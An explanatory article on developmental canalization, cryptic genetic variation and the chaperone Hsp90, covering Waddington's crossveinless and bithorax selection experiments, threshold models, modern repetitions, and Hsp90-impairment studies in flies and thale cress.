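# Canalization, Hsp90 and the release of hidden genetic variation, with a test of the comparison to fine-tuned neural networks

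## Canalization, hidden genetic variation and the chaperone Hsp90

Canalization is the tendency of development to reach the same outcome despite genetic or environmental differences. A house mouse typically grows 19 vibrissae, the long sensory whiskers, but the number varies among mice with a mutation called *Tabby*. *The effect of mutational robustness on the evolvability of multicellular organisms* (Jiang, Kreitman and Reinitz, 2023) cites this as a case in which a mutation releases variation that development otherwise suppresses. When the suppressed variation is inherited, biologists call it cryptic genetic variation. It has little or no visible effect under ordinary conditions but becomes visible under unusual ones.

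Much of the modern research concerns Hsp90, a protein that helps other proteins fold and stay active. In 1998 Suzannah Rutherford and Susan Lindquist reported that fruit flies with too little Hsp90 develop many kinds of deformity, which differ between strains. They proposed that the protein acts as an evolutionary capacitor, which stores genetic variation under normal conditions and releases it under stress. Biologists still disagree about the proposal, partly because it combines several claims.

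### Genetic terms

An organism's genotype is its genetic makeup, and its phenotype is the set of characteristics it develops. The British biologist Conrad Hal Waddington (1942), in *The epigenotype*, stressed that a whole complex of developmental processes lies between the two. Different genotypes can produce the same phenotype. For example, people with one A allele and one O allele (alleles are alternative versions of a gene) have blood group A, as do people with two A alleles.

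Standing variation consists of genetic differences already present in a population, which selection has had time to act on. An example is the allele that lets many adults digest milk, which people have carried for thousands of years. A new mutation has arisen recently and selection has not yet acted on it, as when two parents of average height have a child with achondroplasia, a form of dwarfism. The distinction matters in Hsp90 research. Schell, Mullis and Ehrenreich (2016), in *Modifiers of the Genotype–Phenotype Map*, point out that selection can remove variants whose effects show under normal conditions but may miss those whose effects do not, so a wild population is a biased sample of what mutation produces.

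*Mutational robustness and the role of buffer genes in evolvability* (Tawfeeq, Voordeckers and colleagues, 2024) describes worms in which a mutation has disabled the gene *tbx-9*. Among mutant embryos that happen to have little Hsp90, about 70 percent develop abnormally. This percentage is the mutation's penetrance, the share of individuals with a given genotype that show the trait. The mutation does much less harm in embryos with plenty of Hsp90.

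Epistasis occurs when the effect of one genetic difference depends on another gene. In Labradors, one gene determines whether the coat is black or brown, but a dog with two copies of a certain allele of a second gene is yellow whichever version of the first it carries. Yellow and black Labradors are both common, so breeders have had ample opportunity to select on the coat-colour gene. Cryptic genetic variation often works by the same mechanism, but the conditions that reveal its effects have been rare in the population's history, so selection has had little or no opportunity to act on it.

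### What Waddington meant by canalization

Waddington drew on two main observations in 1942. Embryos form distinct tissues, with no continuous blend between, say, muscle and gut, and wild-type animals (those with the normal form of the species) vary less than mutants do, although they also differ in their genes and surroundings. He concluded that development is generally "adjusted so as to bring about one definite end-result" despite minor variations in conditions (quoted in Surkova, Spirov and colleagues, 2009, *Canalization of Gene Expression in the Drosophila Blastoderm*). He limited this claim to organisms that had undergone natural selection, which he thought caused the adjustment.

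Direct evidence took much longer. Surkova and colleagues required it to show that differences between individuals shrink during development and that the developing system itself causes the shrinking. They studied the early fly embryo, where a maternal protein called Bicoid forms a gradient from head to tail and helps to position the borders of the first zones of gene activity. In their preserved embryos, the point at which Bicoid crossed a given concentration varied with a standard deviation of 4.6 percent of egg length, while the borders varied by only about 1 percent. Measurements in living embryos put the Bicoid figure nearer 2 percent, so the true narrowing may be closer to twofold. In a mathematical model of the gene network, the border of one gene, *hunchback*, varied by 1.3 percent. Switching off the other zone genes' influence on *hunchback* raised this to 4.3 percent. As the model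 had predicted, real embryos without two of those genes also became more variable. The stabilizing mechanism here is a network of genes that regulate one another, and the explanation does not involve a chaperone.

Canalization can act against genetic or environmental disturbances. Waddington's 1953 paper, *Genetic Assimilation of an Acquired Character*, grouped them together as "slight abnormalities of the genotype or of the external environment", but researchers test them differently. They test environmental canalization by raising individuals of one genotype in different environments, and genetic canalization by raising different genotypes in one environment (*The phenotypic variance gradient*). Evidence of environmental canalization therefore does not establish genetic canalization. Masel (2013), in *Q&A*, an introduction to evolutionary capacitors, notes that a yeast screen found many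 genes that stabilize the cell against small accidents of normal development, but that nobody had yet shown that these genes also protect it against mutations.

Researchers also disagree about what "canalization" means. *The phenotypic variance gradient* reserves the word for buffering that evolved under natural selection to stabilize the phenotype, and uses "genetic buffering" for any inherited mechanism that keeps a trait constant. The broader definition of canalization, as a tendency of development whatever its origin, has the advantage of leaving open whether it evolved under such selection until there is evidence.

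### What Hsp90 does

A protein is a chain of amino acids that must fold into a particular shape to work. Chaperones are proteins that help other proteins fold, and Hsp90 (heat shock protein 90) is among the most abundant. *Beyond Folding* (Singh, Ranbhise and colleagues, 2025) puts it at 1 to 2 percent of a cell's protein, rising to 4 to 6 percent under stress, and estimates that about a tenth of human proteins depend on it. Biologists call these proteins its clients. Many are kinases, enzymes that switch other proteins on or off, and others are hormone receptors or transcription factors, which control gene activity.

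Hsp90 molecules work in pairs. *Organismal Roles of Hsp90* (van Oosten-Hawle, 2023) describes a cycle in which an open pair binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. The free ends then come together, the pair breaks down the ATP, and the mature client leaves as the pair reopens. One client is the glucocorticoid receptor, which responds to the hormone cortisol. Another chaperone, Hsp70, first acts on the receptor, and a helper protein called Hop brings the two together with Hsp90. The receptor is still inactive at this stage. After the ATP is broken down, Hsp70 and Hop leave, a protein called p23 takes their place, and the receptor can bind cortisol. Without these steps, a cell may contain plenty of receptor and still respond poorly to cortisol.

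Heat and many poisons damage other proteins, which then occupy chaperones. In *A Flurry of Folding Problems*, Lindquist told Gitschier that cells normally need only a little of their Hsp90 but need all of it under stress, so stress can use up the spare folding capacity. Hsp90's regular clients then get less help with folding. Suppose that one strain of fly carries a slightly unstable version of a kinase. The kinase works while Hsp90 is plentiful, so the strain looks like any other. When Hsp90 is scarce, the kinase fails and the part of development it controls goes wrong.

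The affected variant does not have to be in a client protein. Masel notes that the consequences also depend on variants in genes that act further down the same signalling pathway. Tawfeeq and colleagues report a yeast study in which most of the variants that Hsp90 buffered lay outside the protein-coding parts of genes, often in the regions that control when a gene is active. Such variants do not produce misshapen proteins for Hsp90 to rescue, so Hsp90 more likely buffers them through client kinases and transcription factors that act on those genes.

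Stresses differ widely in how much they reduce free Hsp90 in yeast, as Alford and Brandman (2018) showed in *Quantification of Hsp90 availability reveals differential coupling to the heat shock response*. They gave the cells a mammalian glucocorticoid receptor and a gene for a fluorescent protein that the receptor switches on, so that the fluorescence after a dose of hormone indicated how much Hsp90 was free. With untreated cells set at 1 unit, a drug that blocks Hsp90 directly lowered the value to 0.2. Every stress they tried set off the heat shock response, the cell's general response to damaged proteins, but not every stress reduced free Hsp90. Arsenite and canavanine (a false amino acid that cells build into their proteins by mistake) reduced it strongly, while AZC, another false amino acid, hardly changed it. Ethanol raised it slightly at low doses and cut it sharply at high ones. At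 39°C, the loss of free Hsp90 explained only part of the heat shock response. Because stresses differ so much in their effect on Hsp90, an argument about a particular natural stress needs a measurement of that stress.

The shortage also tends to correct itself. Van Oosten-Hawle explains that under normal conditions, chaperones including Hsp90 keep the transcription factor HSF1 inactive. When damaged proteins draw the chaperones away, HSF1 moves to the nucleus and switches on the genes for more chaperones. Once the supply has recovered, chaperones bind HSF1 again. A cell that restores its supply quickly may expose its hidden variants only briefly.

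### Buffers and potentiators

A buffer is a gene or process that reduces the visible effects of other genetic differences. A potentiator is one that other genetic differences need to have an effect. Hsp90 buffers some variants and potentiates others. The invented figures below are bristle counts for flies that differ only in whether they carry allele A or allele B of a single gene. The left-hand pair of columns is for a gene that Hsp90 buffers, and the right-hand pair is for a gene that it potentiates.

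| Hsp90 | Buffered gene, allele A | Buffered gene, allele B | Potentiated gene, allele A | Potentiated gene, allele B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 10 | 10 | 10 | 14 |
| Impaired | 9 | 13 | 9 | 9 |

When Hsp90 is impaired, the difference between A and B within a row goes from 0 to 4 for the buffered gene and from 4 to 0 for the potentiated gene. Flies with allele A lose one bristle in both cases. That loss is a direct effect of the impairment and reveals no genetic variation, which is why an experiment needs at least two genotypes and two states of Hsp90. The epistasis between the gene and Hsp90 is the change in the difference between A and B, which is +4 for the buffered gene and −4 for the potentiated gene.

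Tawfeeq and colleagues describe a case of potentiation in yeast. One allele of the gene *PDR8* makes a strain resistant to the bile salt deoxycholate, but the strain loses this resistance when researchers inhibit Hsp90.

Experiments often measure only the total spread of a trait, which can mislead because it can stay the same while the effects of individual genes change. If half the flies carry A and half carry B, a difference of 4 bristles gives a variance of 4 (every fly is 2 away from the mean, and 2² = 4). If a population varies in three buffered genes and three potentiated ones, all with effects of this size that add up, and the alleles are combined at random, the variance is 12 whether Hsp90 is working or impaired, although the genes responsible are entirely different. Besides the two cases in the table, Schell and colleagues also describe variants whose effect grows or shrinks when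 Hsp90 fails, and variants whose effect changes sign. An allele that adds 2 bristles in one state and removes 2 in the other leaves the spread unchanged.

For this reason, Schell and colleagues prefer to call Hsp90 a "global modifier" and speak of epistasis throughout. Tawfeeq and colleagues instead extend "buffer gene" to cover potentiation, which can cause confusion. The narrower senses are worth keeping because the term "capacitor" depends on them. A capacitor is a buffer that lets cryptic variation build up and can release it when impaired. Potentiation cannot store variation this way, since selection can act on a potentiated variant as long as Hsp90 works.

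### The capacitor hypothesis as a chain of claims

Siegal and Masel (2012), in *Hsp90 depletion goes wild*, distinguish a narrow reading of the fly results from an expansive one. The narrow reading is that Hsp90 is one contributor to organisms' resistance to mutation. The expansive reading is that Hsp90's failure under stress promotes evolvability, the capacity of a population to produce heritable variation that selection can use. Getting from the narrow reading to the expansive one takes several steps, each of which needs its own evidence.

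1. Populations carry hidden variation. Individuals that look alike under ordinary conditions must differ under unusual ones, and their offspring must inherit the differences.
2. Hsp90 hides it. Researchers must impair Hsp90 specifically and show that the variants were there beforehand. A severe loss of Hsp90 can itself cause genetic change, by setting mobile pieces of DNA loose in flies or by altering the number of chromosomes in yeast. Siegal and Masel judge that both take a deeper loss than the release of existing variation does.
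3. Stress releases it. A drug or a laboratory mutation shows what would happen if Hsp90 failed. It remains to show that conditions in the wild impair the protein enough.
4. Some of it is useful. This calls for measurements of survival and reproduction, preferably in the environment that caused the release. Siegal and Masel describe many of the fly deformities as "monstrous" and irrelevant to adaptation.
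5. Selection can fix it. The trait has to stay visible for enough generations for selection to work on it, and it must eventually appear without the stress, the change known as genetic assimilation. Hsp90 must then be able to return to normal. Siegal and Masel found no evidence on how long the release lasts.
6. The arrangement evolved for that purpose. Cells need working kinases and receptors every day, which is reason enough to have Hsp90. Tawfeeq and colleagues allow that its buffering may be a by-product of this work. To show otherwise, one would need evidence that selection favoured the storage and release of variation because of the adaptations that followed.

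The last claim does not follow from the first five. Masel does not consider such a claim far-fetched in principle. She compares a capacitor to an annual plant that leaves some of its seeds dormant each year. Dormancy slightly reduces the plant's reproduction in most years but protects against a bad season, and biologists accept that selection can favour such bet-hedging. Her worked example, though, is a yeast prion, a protein that switches between two self-perpetuating forms and passes its state to daughter cells for many generations. It is unknown whether an Hsp90 shortage lasts that long.

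Two of the claims, that hidden variation exists and that selection can fix it, are older than any work on Hsp90. Waddington tested both in the 1950s with flies he exposed to heat or ether.

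## Waddington's selection experiments and their repetitions

### Crossveinless wings

Two short crossveins link the long veins of a fruit fly's wing. In a wild strain from Edinburgh, the posterior one was intact in every fly that Waddington raised at 25°C. When he kept pupae of the strain at 40°C for four hours, about a third of the adults had a gap in that vein or lacked it. A trait that imitates a mutant but is caused by the environment is called a phenocopy, a concept that Nijhout, in *Genetic assimilation, robustness and plasticity are key processes*, traces to the geneticist Richard Goldschmidt. Waddington had no reason to think that a broken crossvein helps a fly in the heat, but he wanted to know whether selection could make the trait appear without the heat.

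Waddington bred two lines and gave the heat shock to every generation of both. He bred the upward line only from flies with a broken or missing crossvein, and the downward line only from flies with normal wings. He usually scored one to three thousand flies per line in each generation.

| Generation | Crossveinless after heat shock, upward line | Crossveinless after heat shock, downward line |
|---|---|---|
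| Start | 34% | 34% |
| 3 | 23% | 16% |
| 4 | 36% | 18% |
| 5 | 62% | 34% |
| 10 | 71% | 24% |
| 16 | 85% | 7% |
| 20 | 98% | 23% |
| 23 | 97% | 14% |

From generation 5, Waddington treated only pupae aged 21 to 23 hours, the most sensitive age, instead of 17 to 23 hours as before. The frequency jumped in both lines at that point, so much of the rise came from better timing rather than selection. He could not explain why the downward line rebounded after generation 16.

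Waddington also examined flies from the upward line that had not been heat-shocked. A few crossveinless flies first appeared among them in generation 14, and by generation 16 they made up 1 to 2 percent. (A preliminary note, Waddington (1951), *Selection of the genetic basis of an acquired character*, puts the first cases in generation 12.) He mated these crossveinless flies in pairs and kept selecting among their descendants without heat shock. Four of the resulting "high" lines were 67 to 95 percent crossveinless at 25°C. After seven or eight more generations, the range was 77 to 99 percent. This was the first demonstration of genetic assimilation.

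The trait still depended on rearing temperature. At 18°C the high lines were 99 to 100 percent crossveinless, and another line from the same stock was 19 percent crossveinless at 25°C and 91 percent at 18°C. Waddington found it odd that cool rearing favoured a trait first produced by heat, but he saw no reason why a brief shock and a mild, lifelong difference in temperature should have the same effect.

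Crosses showed that several genes were involved, not the single gene Waddington had suspected in 1951. In one cross, about 40 percent of the sons that inherited a high line's X chromosome were crossveinless, against 2 of 480 sons that inherited an X from another stock. A gene known to remove crossveins lies on the X, but parts of the chromosome far from that gene also had an effect, as did the third chromosome.

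### The bithorax experiment

Flies have two halteres, small club-shaped organs behind the wings that they use for balance. Exposing embryos to ether vapour makes some develop enlarged halteres that resemble a second pair of wings, as in the *bithorax* mutant. Waddington selected for this response in the 1950s. *Bithorax* flies appeared among untreated individuals in fewer than 30 generations, according to *Inheritance of Acquired Traits in Insects and Other Animals*.

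The genetic basis of this result is less clear than that of the crossveinless one. The assimilated stock carried a genetic factor with a maternal effect. Mothers with two copies of it had some *bithorax* offspring, even when the rest of their genes were wild-type. The factor may have arisen by mutation during the experiment, or a few flies may have carried it from the start. A repetition in 1996 gave better evidence of standing variation. Eight generations of selection raised the response to ether from 13 percent to a plateau of 45 percent, and breeding from unaffected flies lowered it. Selection had favoured particular variants of *Ubx*, a gene that controls the development of the halteres.

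Some biologists think ordinary genetics does not fully explain these results. *Conrad Waddington and the origin of epigenetics* presents them as a case in which flies passed on an acquired trait by "soft" inheritance, through changes in how genes are controlled, before it became part of standard genetic inheritance. Waddington himself attributed the results to canalization. He thought selection had stabilized development along a new path until flies followed it without the heat or the ether. The results can be explained more simply without soft inheritance or canalization.

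### The threshold model

Dworkin (2005) credits Stern (1958) and Bateman (1959) with alternatives to Waddington's explanation, including selection on a threshold. In a threshold model, every pupa has a liability, a single number that combines all the genetic differences and accidents of development that push it towards losing the crossvein. *Evolution of genetic assimilation* represents the liability as a substance's concentration, which varies from fly to fly. A pupa loses the crossvein only if its liability exceeds a threshold, which heat shock lowers.

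In this example, liability is normally distributed and starts with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The threshold is 3 under normal conditions and 0.25 after heat shock. The table shows the share of flies above each threshold as selection raises the mean.

| Mean liability | Crossveinless without heat shock | Crossveinless after heat shock |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.13% | 40% |
| 1 | 2.3% | 77% |
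| 2 | 16% | 96% |
| 3 | 50% | 99.7% |

Before selection, only about one fly in 740 lacks the crossvein without heat shock, so a sample of a few hundred would probably contain none. A fly with a liability of 0 and a fly with a liability of 2 look the same at 25°C, but only the second loses its crossvein after heat shock. To the extent that this difference in liability is inherited, it is cryptic genetic variation. Once selection has raised the mean liability by 2 standard deviations, the threshold without heat shock is only 1 standard deviation above the mean, and 16 percent of flies are crossveinless without heat shock.

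The model also accounts for the pace of the experiment. In the first generation, the 40 percent of flies that respond to heat have an average liability of 0.96. If a third of that advantage passes to their offspring, the mean rises by about 0.3. Once 96 percent respond, the selected parents are only 0.09 above average, so selection by heat shock has little further effect. Breeding instead from the 16 percent that are crossveinless without heat gives parents 1.5 above average. Waddington's upward line also levelled off, and he obtained his high lines after he began to select among untreated flies.

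This process does not require the broken crossvein to be inherited as an acquired trait. The heat lowers the threshold in the treated pupae without changing their genes, and their offspring inherit the alleles that made them respond. The process also does not require canalization to break down, in the sense of a buffer failing and letting alleles have larger effects. Each allele adds the same amount to the liability with or without heat, and the spread of liabilities stays at 1 throughout. Development is still canalized in the broad sense that flies with very different liabilities grow the same wing, but the threshold alone can produce that uniformity.

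Waddington came close to this explanation in 1953. He suggested that the genes' effects add up and that the original stock never had enough of these genes together to pass "some crucial threshold". We can also use his counts to roughly check the invented figures. In generation 16, 85 percent of treated flies were crossveinless, so their mean was about 1 standard deviation above the heat-shock threshold. Among untreated flies, 1 to 2 percent were crossveinless, so the mean was 2.1 to 2.3 standard deviations below the normal threshold. Heat shock therefore lowered the threshold by a little over 3 standard deviations, compared with 2.75 in the example.

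*Evolution of genetic assimilation* offers a second version, in which selection widens the distribution without moving the mean. This would be a loss of canalization, and it too would produce some crossveinless flies without heat. But it cannot explain Waddington's upward line. Widening a normal distribution around a fixed mean moves the share above any threshold towards 50 percent, and the upward line reached 97 percent, so the mean must have moved. It is harder to tell from his data whether the spread also changed. *The genetics of phenotypic plasticity. XV* points out that his experiments are open to more than one interpretation because he scored yes-or-no traits in only two environments.

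### Where the variation came from

The threshold model works equally well whether the alleles were in the population from the start or arose during the experiment. Waddington thought new mutations were not needed to explain his results. His lines differed in several genes, so heat would have had to cause several mutations, and each would have begun in one fly among thousands, with too few generations to spread. He added that the response to selection began immediately. The table supports this only loosely. The frequency among treated flies in the upward line fell at first, although the two lines had separated by generation 3.

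K. G. Bateman, Waddington's graduate student, ran a more direct test by repeating the crossveinless selection in an isogenic strain, whose members are genetically almost identical. Marzec, Pelletier and colleagues (2022) recount in *Reexamining Waddington* that the response to heat shock did not increase over the generations and the trait did not assimilate. If heat shock regularly caused suitable mutations, or if flies passed on the acquired trait by soft inheritance, the isogenic strain should have responded to selection too. The result is evidence against new mutations as a dependable source of the variation, but it does not exclude them in every case, because a rare mutation could have failed to occur during the experiment.

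Bateman herself found a probable exception in an experiment on "dumpy" wings, which she produced by heating pupae aged 16 to 18 hours to 40°C. She published it separately from *The genetic assimilation of four venation phenocopies* (1959, reprinted 2005). *The genetic assimilation of the dumpy phenocopy* (Bateman 1959) reports that selection over 30 generations brought the response to 95 percent, even though she cut the treatment from four and a half hours to two. Weakly dumpy wings first appeared in untreated flies in generation 25. Eight further generations of selection gave a stock in which 58 percent of flies had them without heat.

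In that stock, the trait appeared only in flies with one particular allele of the *dumpy* gene, an allele that kills any fly with two copies. Bateman suggested that the heat shock had created this allele during the experiment, and she regarded this as the main difference from the crossveinless case. Other genes modified the allele's effect. Assimilation can therefore combine a new mutation with older variation, so the dumpy and crossveinless results do not contradict each other.

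Fanti, Piacentini and colleagues (2017), in *Canalization by Selection of de Novo Induced Mutations*, proposed new mutations as the general explanation for results like Waddington's. As Genes to Genomes recounts, they followed his procedure with flies from natural populations and focused on four abnormal phenotypes. They found that heat shock produces both visible abnormalities and mutations in the germline, the cells that give rise to eggs and sperm. If a breeder keeps selecting flies with an abnormality, some will eventually carry a new mutation that causes the same abnormality, and that mutation will spread. It then looks as if the original response to heat has become hereditary. Transposons, which are mobile pieces of DNA, are a plausible source of such mutations because heat can mobilize them, as can a severe loss of Hsp90.

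New mutations most easily explain a trait that a single mutation can produce, but Waddington's crosses had already shown that the assimilated crossveinless trait depends on several genes. Testing whether new mutations also explain that trait required repeating the experiment with many independent lines and sequencing them.

Marzec and colleagues repeated Waddington's experiment with the descendants of more than 1,000 wild flies from a Michigan orchard. They selected six lines for the loss of the crossvein after heat shock and three against it, and kept three more in the laboratory without heat or selection. Each line started from 50 pairs. They heated the pupae to 37.5°C rather than Waddington's 40°C, which killed so many that survival itself would have been a strong form of selection. Flies that lacked the crossvein without heat shock first appeared in generation 15, close to Waddington's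 figure, and all six lines selected for the trait assimilated it.

They used three methods to look for new mutations of large effect:

- **Crosses between assimilated lines.** If each line had its own new mutation, hybrids would carry only one copy of each, and the crossvein would mostly return unless the mutations were dominant. In fact hybrids were crossveinless almost as often as their parents. Hybrids with the unselected lines rarely were, which argues against dominance.
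- **Crosses with deletion strains.** These strains lack one copy of a short stretch of chromosome, so the hybrid depends on the assimilated line's version of the genes there. The deletions covered 78 genes known to affect crossveins. One large mutation per line should have made one gene stand out. Many genes contributed, in combinations that partly overlapped between lines.
- **Sequencing.** A new mutation that selection carries quickly to high frequency takes the neighbouring DNA with it and leaves a long stretch with little variation. None of the lines had such a stretch.

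The same mutations could have arisen separately in all the lines only if the mutation rate were at least 1,000 times current estimates for fruit flies. Marzec and colleagues allow that some new mutations of small effect may have contributed, but most of the response came from standing variation. This is the best evidence so far that hidden variation exists for this trait, which is the first claim of the capacitor hypothesis.

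Natural selection may act on the alleles behind the response to heat shock even in ordinary conditions, when the wing looks normal. At low larval density, fewer flies survived to adulthood in the upward lines than in the downward lines, even without heat. When Marzec and colleagues stopped selecting, the response to heat shock declined within five generations. The alleles therefore seem to reduce fitness, though the effect might be smaller in the wild, where so many of them would seldom occur together in one fly.

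A recent experiment on another trait shows that the label "inbred" can be misleading. Sabarís, Schuettengruber and colleagues (2025), in *A mechanistic basis for genetic assimilation in natural fly populations*, selected for extra wing veins in four inbred lines and in a mixture of all four. The mixture assimilated the trait from generation 8. Two of the inbred lines died out after three generations of heat shock, and a third never assimilated the trait, but the fourth, D907, did.

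Sequencing showed that the inbred line D907 had 3.9 times as much genetic variation as the line that failed to assimilate, so its assimilation need not be explained by new mutations or soft inheritance. Some D907 flies carried a long inverted segment of chromosome 3, which had kept two versions of that region from mixing during the inbreeding. One version included an old transposon insertion in the gene *Cad96Ca*, which probably lowers the gene's activity, and selection spread this version to every fly in the line. No new transposon insertion exceeded a frequency of 50 percent in any assimilated line. The few above 10 percent lay outside the protein-coding parts of genes and were not near any gene whose activity had changed.

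### Tests for a change in canalization

Standing variation was also part of Waddington's explanation, so finding it does not decide between his account and the threshold model. In *A theoretical perspective on Waddington's genetic assimilation experiments*, Raju, Xue and Leibler (2023) reexamined his results and those of the repetitions, and identified three quantities that need better measurement: the gradual rise in penetrance, the delay before the trait appears without its trigger (which varies a good deal), and how often selection makes the flies unviable.

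| Trait | Trigger | First cases without the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Crossveinless, 1953 | 40°C for 4 hours | Generation 14 |
| *Bithorax*, 1950s | Ether vapour | Before generation 30 |
| Dumpy, 1959 | 40°C for 4½ hours, later 2 | Generation 25 |
| Crossveinless, 2022 | 37.5°C for 4 hours | Generation 15 |
| Extra veins, 2025 | 40°C for 4 hours | Generation 8 |

These numbers depend partly on how strictly the experimenters selected and how many untreated flies they examined, so a longer delay alone is not a sign of stronger canalization.

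In the model that Raju and colleagues propose, each developing fly follows one of two paths, partly by chance. An external signal such as heat, or a variable inside the organism, can push it onto the unusual path. If selection shifts the internal variable far enough, flies take the unusual path without the signal. The share of flies that take it is the penetrance, and across a population the process looks like Bateman's distribution moving past a threshold. Xue, in *From epigenetic landscape to genetic assimilation*, describes the model's agreement with the experiments as qualitative. Since the developmental paths and the threshold both describe the same results, we cannot tell from Waddington's frequencies whether canalization changed.

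Disturbing the selected flies in other ways can test one common reading of Waddington's account. On this reading, development is well buffered in flies that reliably have the crossvein and in flies that reliably lack it, but lines moving from one state to the other should be less stable and more disturbed by new mutations. Marzec and colleagues fed males a chemical that causes mutations and scored more than 100,000 of their descendants for wing and eye defects. The upward lines were no more sensitive to the mutations than the others. Among flies whose ancestors had not received the chemical, the heat-shocked lines had no excess of new mutations either. They also raised flies from all the lines at six temperatures between 16 and 31°C, and wing size and shape responded in much the same way in every line.

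Assimilation like Waddington's can therefore occur within 25 generations without a general change in how well development resists disturbance. However, the wing defects counted in the broad mutation test included damage to the anterior crossvein but apparently not to the posterior one, which was the vein under selection. A change in buffering that affected only the posterior crossvein could have gone undetected. How canalization might evolve over longer periods is a question for mathematical models.

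The simplest threshold model assumes that heat lowers the threshold equally for every genotype, so selection with and without heat should favour the same alleles. Sabarís and colleagues could compare the two kinds of selection because their mixed population had enough flies with extra veins for selection to work without heat shock. Some genes, including *Cad96Ca*, changed in both sets of lines, while others changed consistently in only one. Heat therefore seems to alter the effects of particular alleles as well as the overall ease of producing extra veins, a form of cryptic variation that a single threshold does not account for.

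In D907, selection with and without heat also lowered the activity of *Hsp83*, the fly gene for Hsp90. Flies with one disabled copy of *Hsp83* can develop extra veins. This result does not show whether the shortage of Hsp90 disturbs the veins directly or exposes the effects of other alleles.

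## Experiments that impair Hsp90 in flies and plants

### The fly experiments of 1998

Flies have a single gene for Hsp90, called *Hsp83*, and die without a working copy. Flies with one working copy survive and usually look normal, but Rutherford and Lindquist noticed that about 1 or 2 percent had a deformity, which could affect almost any part of the adult body, including the eyes, wings, legs and bristles. Larvae that ate geldanamycin, a drug that blocks Hsp90, also grew into adults with deformities, so the cause was not some other mutation in the *Hsp83* stocks. The deformities appeared both in laboratory strains and in flies from wild populations.

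The kind of deformity depended on the strain. Eye defects were typical of one strain and wing defects of another. Rutherford and Lindquist inferred that the strains carried different hidden variants and that the shortage of Hsp90 exposed them, because random damage to development should have produced much the same mixture of defects in every strain.

They then selected for two of the traits, a deformed eye and a wing abnormality. The eye lines started from one deformed male and three or four normal females of the same stock. The trait became common in "high" lines, bred from deformed flies, and appeared only occasionally in "low" lines, bred from normal flies. Sangster, Queitsch and Lindquist (2003), in *Hsp90 and chromatin*, describe both traits as close to fixation after several generations of selection.

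The traits also stopped depending on the *Hsp83* mutation. A DNA test identified flies with two normal copies of the gene, and these flies now developed the deformities too. Waddington had found the same result using heat instead of a shortage of Hsp90, and the threshold model explains both results in the same way. The evidence suggested that several genetic factors contributed to each trait.

These experiments show that the deformities have an inherited basis on which selection can act. But a response to selection does not show whether the flies inherit old differences in DNA, new mutations or some lasting change in how genes are controlled. Other researchers later proposed each of the last two explanations. The deformities were also drastic, so researchers went on to measure the fitness of the deformed-eye lines and to look for more useful traits in cavefish and flour beetles.

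### Thale cress

Thale cress (*Arabidopsis thaliana*) normally fertilizes itself, so the seeds of an inbred line are almost genetically identical. Researchers can therefore grow many copies of one genotype with and without working Hsp90, which is difficult with flies. In 2002 Christine Queitsch, Todd Sangster and Lindquist did this with several wild strains and with recombinant inbred lines. Breeders make such lines by crossing two strains and letting the descendants fertilize themselves for many generations, until each line carries a fixed mixture of the two parents' genes. Seedlings grown on an Hsp90 inhibitor developed unusual leaf shapes, colours and patterns of growth, and some of these abnormalities were typical of particular lines.

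Geldanamycin breaks down in light, so it is awkward to use on plants for long. In *Phenotypic Diversity and Altered Environmental Plasticity in Arabidopsis thaliana with Reduced Hsp90* (2007), Sangster, Bahrami and colleagues instead used plants with permanently reduced Hsp90. The same group then looked for the genes responsible in two 2008 papers. In one, they used crosses between wild strains in which Hsp90 was permanently reduced and measured life-history traits such as flowering time. In the other, they treated recombinant inbred lines with an inhibitor and also measured how much plants of the same line differed.

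Both relied on genetic mapping. At each of many places in the genome, some lines carry one parent's version and the rest carry the other's. If the two groups differ in average height, a gene near that place probably affects height. If the difference changes when Hsp90 is scarce, the gene's effect depends on Hsp90. The 2008 results implied that, in a cross between two wild strains, nearly every measurable trait would have at least one such gene. This estimate includes variants that Hsp90 potentiates as well as those it buffers, so it does not mean that every trait has a hidden store of variation.

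Simpler comparisons measure whether line averages spread out when Hsp90 is impaired. One objection is that plants of the same line also become more variable, which alone can spread out the averages. Suppose researchers measure five plants per line, and stem length within a line normally has a standard deviation of 2 millimetres. Chance then adds 2²/5 = 0.8 to the variance of the line averages. If impairing Hsp90 doubles the standard deviation to 4 millimetres, chance adds 4²/5 = 3.2. The lines appear to have diverged, although the genetic differences between them have not changed.

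Measuring more plants per line reduces the problem, and researchers can also estimate the contribution of chance and subtract it. The objection applies less to mapping, because random differences between plants tend to obscure a gene's effect. However, a gene that passes a statistical test only when Hsp90 is scarce may have had nearly the same effect when Hsp90 was at normal levels, just below the cut-off. Researchers therefore have to test whether the size of the effect changed.

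The plants and flies in these experiments carried mostly standing variation, so the results may not extend to new mutations. The yeast experiments in *Selection Transforms the Landscape of Genetic Variation Interacting with Hsp90* suggest that Hsp90 tends to buffer variation that has survived selection but to potentiate new mutations.

### Bristles and wings

Evolution probably depends more on small differences in ordinary traits than on deformed eyes. Milton, Ulane and Rutherford (2006), in *Control of Canalization and Evolvability by Hsp90*, tested seven such traits in flies. They first backcrossed an *Hsp83* mutation into a highly inbred strain for more than 35 generations. They then crossed females with one mutant copy to males from nine inbred lines that came from a wild population. Half of the sons in each cross inherited the mutation, but they were otherwise almost identical to their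 brothers and grew up in the same vials. The researchers measured 50 sons with the mutation and 50 without it from each cross, 900 in all.

The table gives the standard deviation of each trait as a percentage of its average.

| Trait | Normal Hsp90 | Reduced Hsp90 | Clear change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scutellar bristles (usually 4) | 3.3% | 7.8% | Yes |
| Thoracic bristles (about 22) | 2.0% | 3.4% | Yes |
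| Orbital bristles (about 16) | 6.7% | 9.0% | Yes |
| Ocellar bristles (about 7) | 13.6% | 14.8% | No |
| Sternopleural bristles (about 19) | 9.2% | 9.7% | No |
| Vibrissae (about 29) | 8.7% | 9.5% | No |
| Wing area | 3.1% | 3.3% | No |

Eight flies with normal Hsp90 had an unusual number of scutellar bristles, compared with 35 flies with the mutation. Loss of Hsp90 mostly destabilized traits that hardly vary in normal flies. Wing area was an exception, as it varied as little as scutellar bristle number but stayed stable when Hsp90 was scarce. One difference is that wing area is continuous, whereas the number of scutellar bristles is a whole number, normally four.

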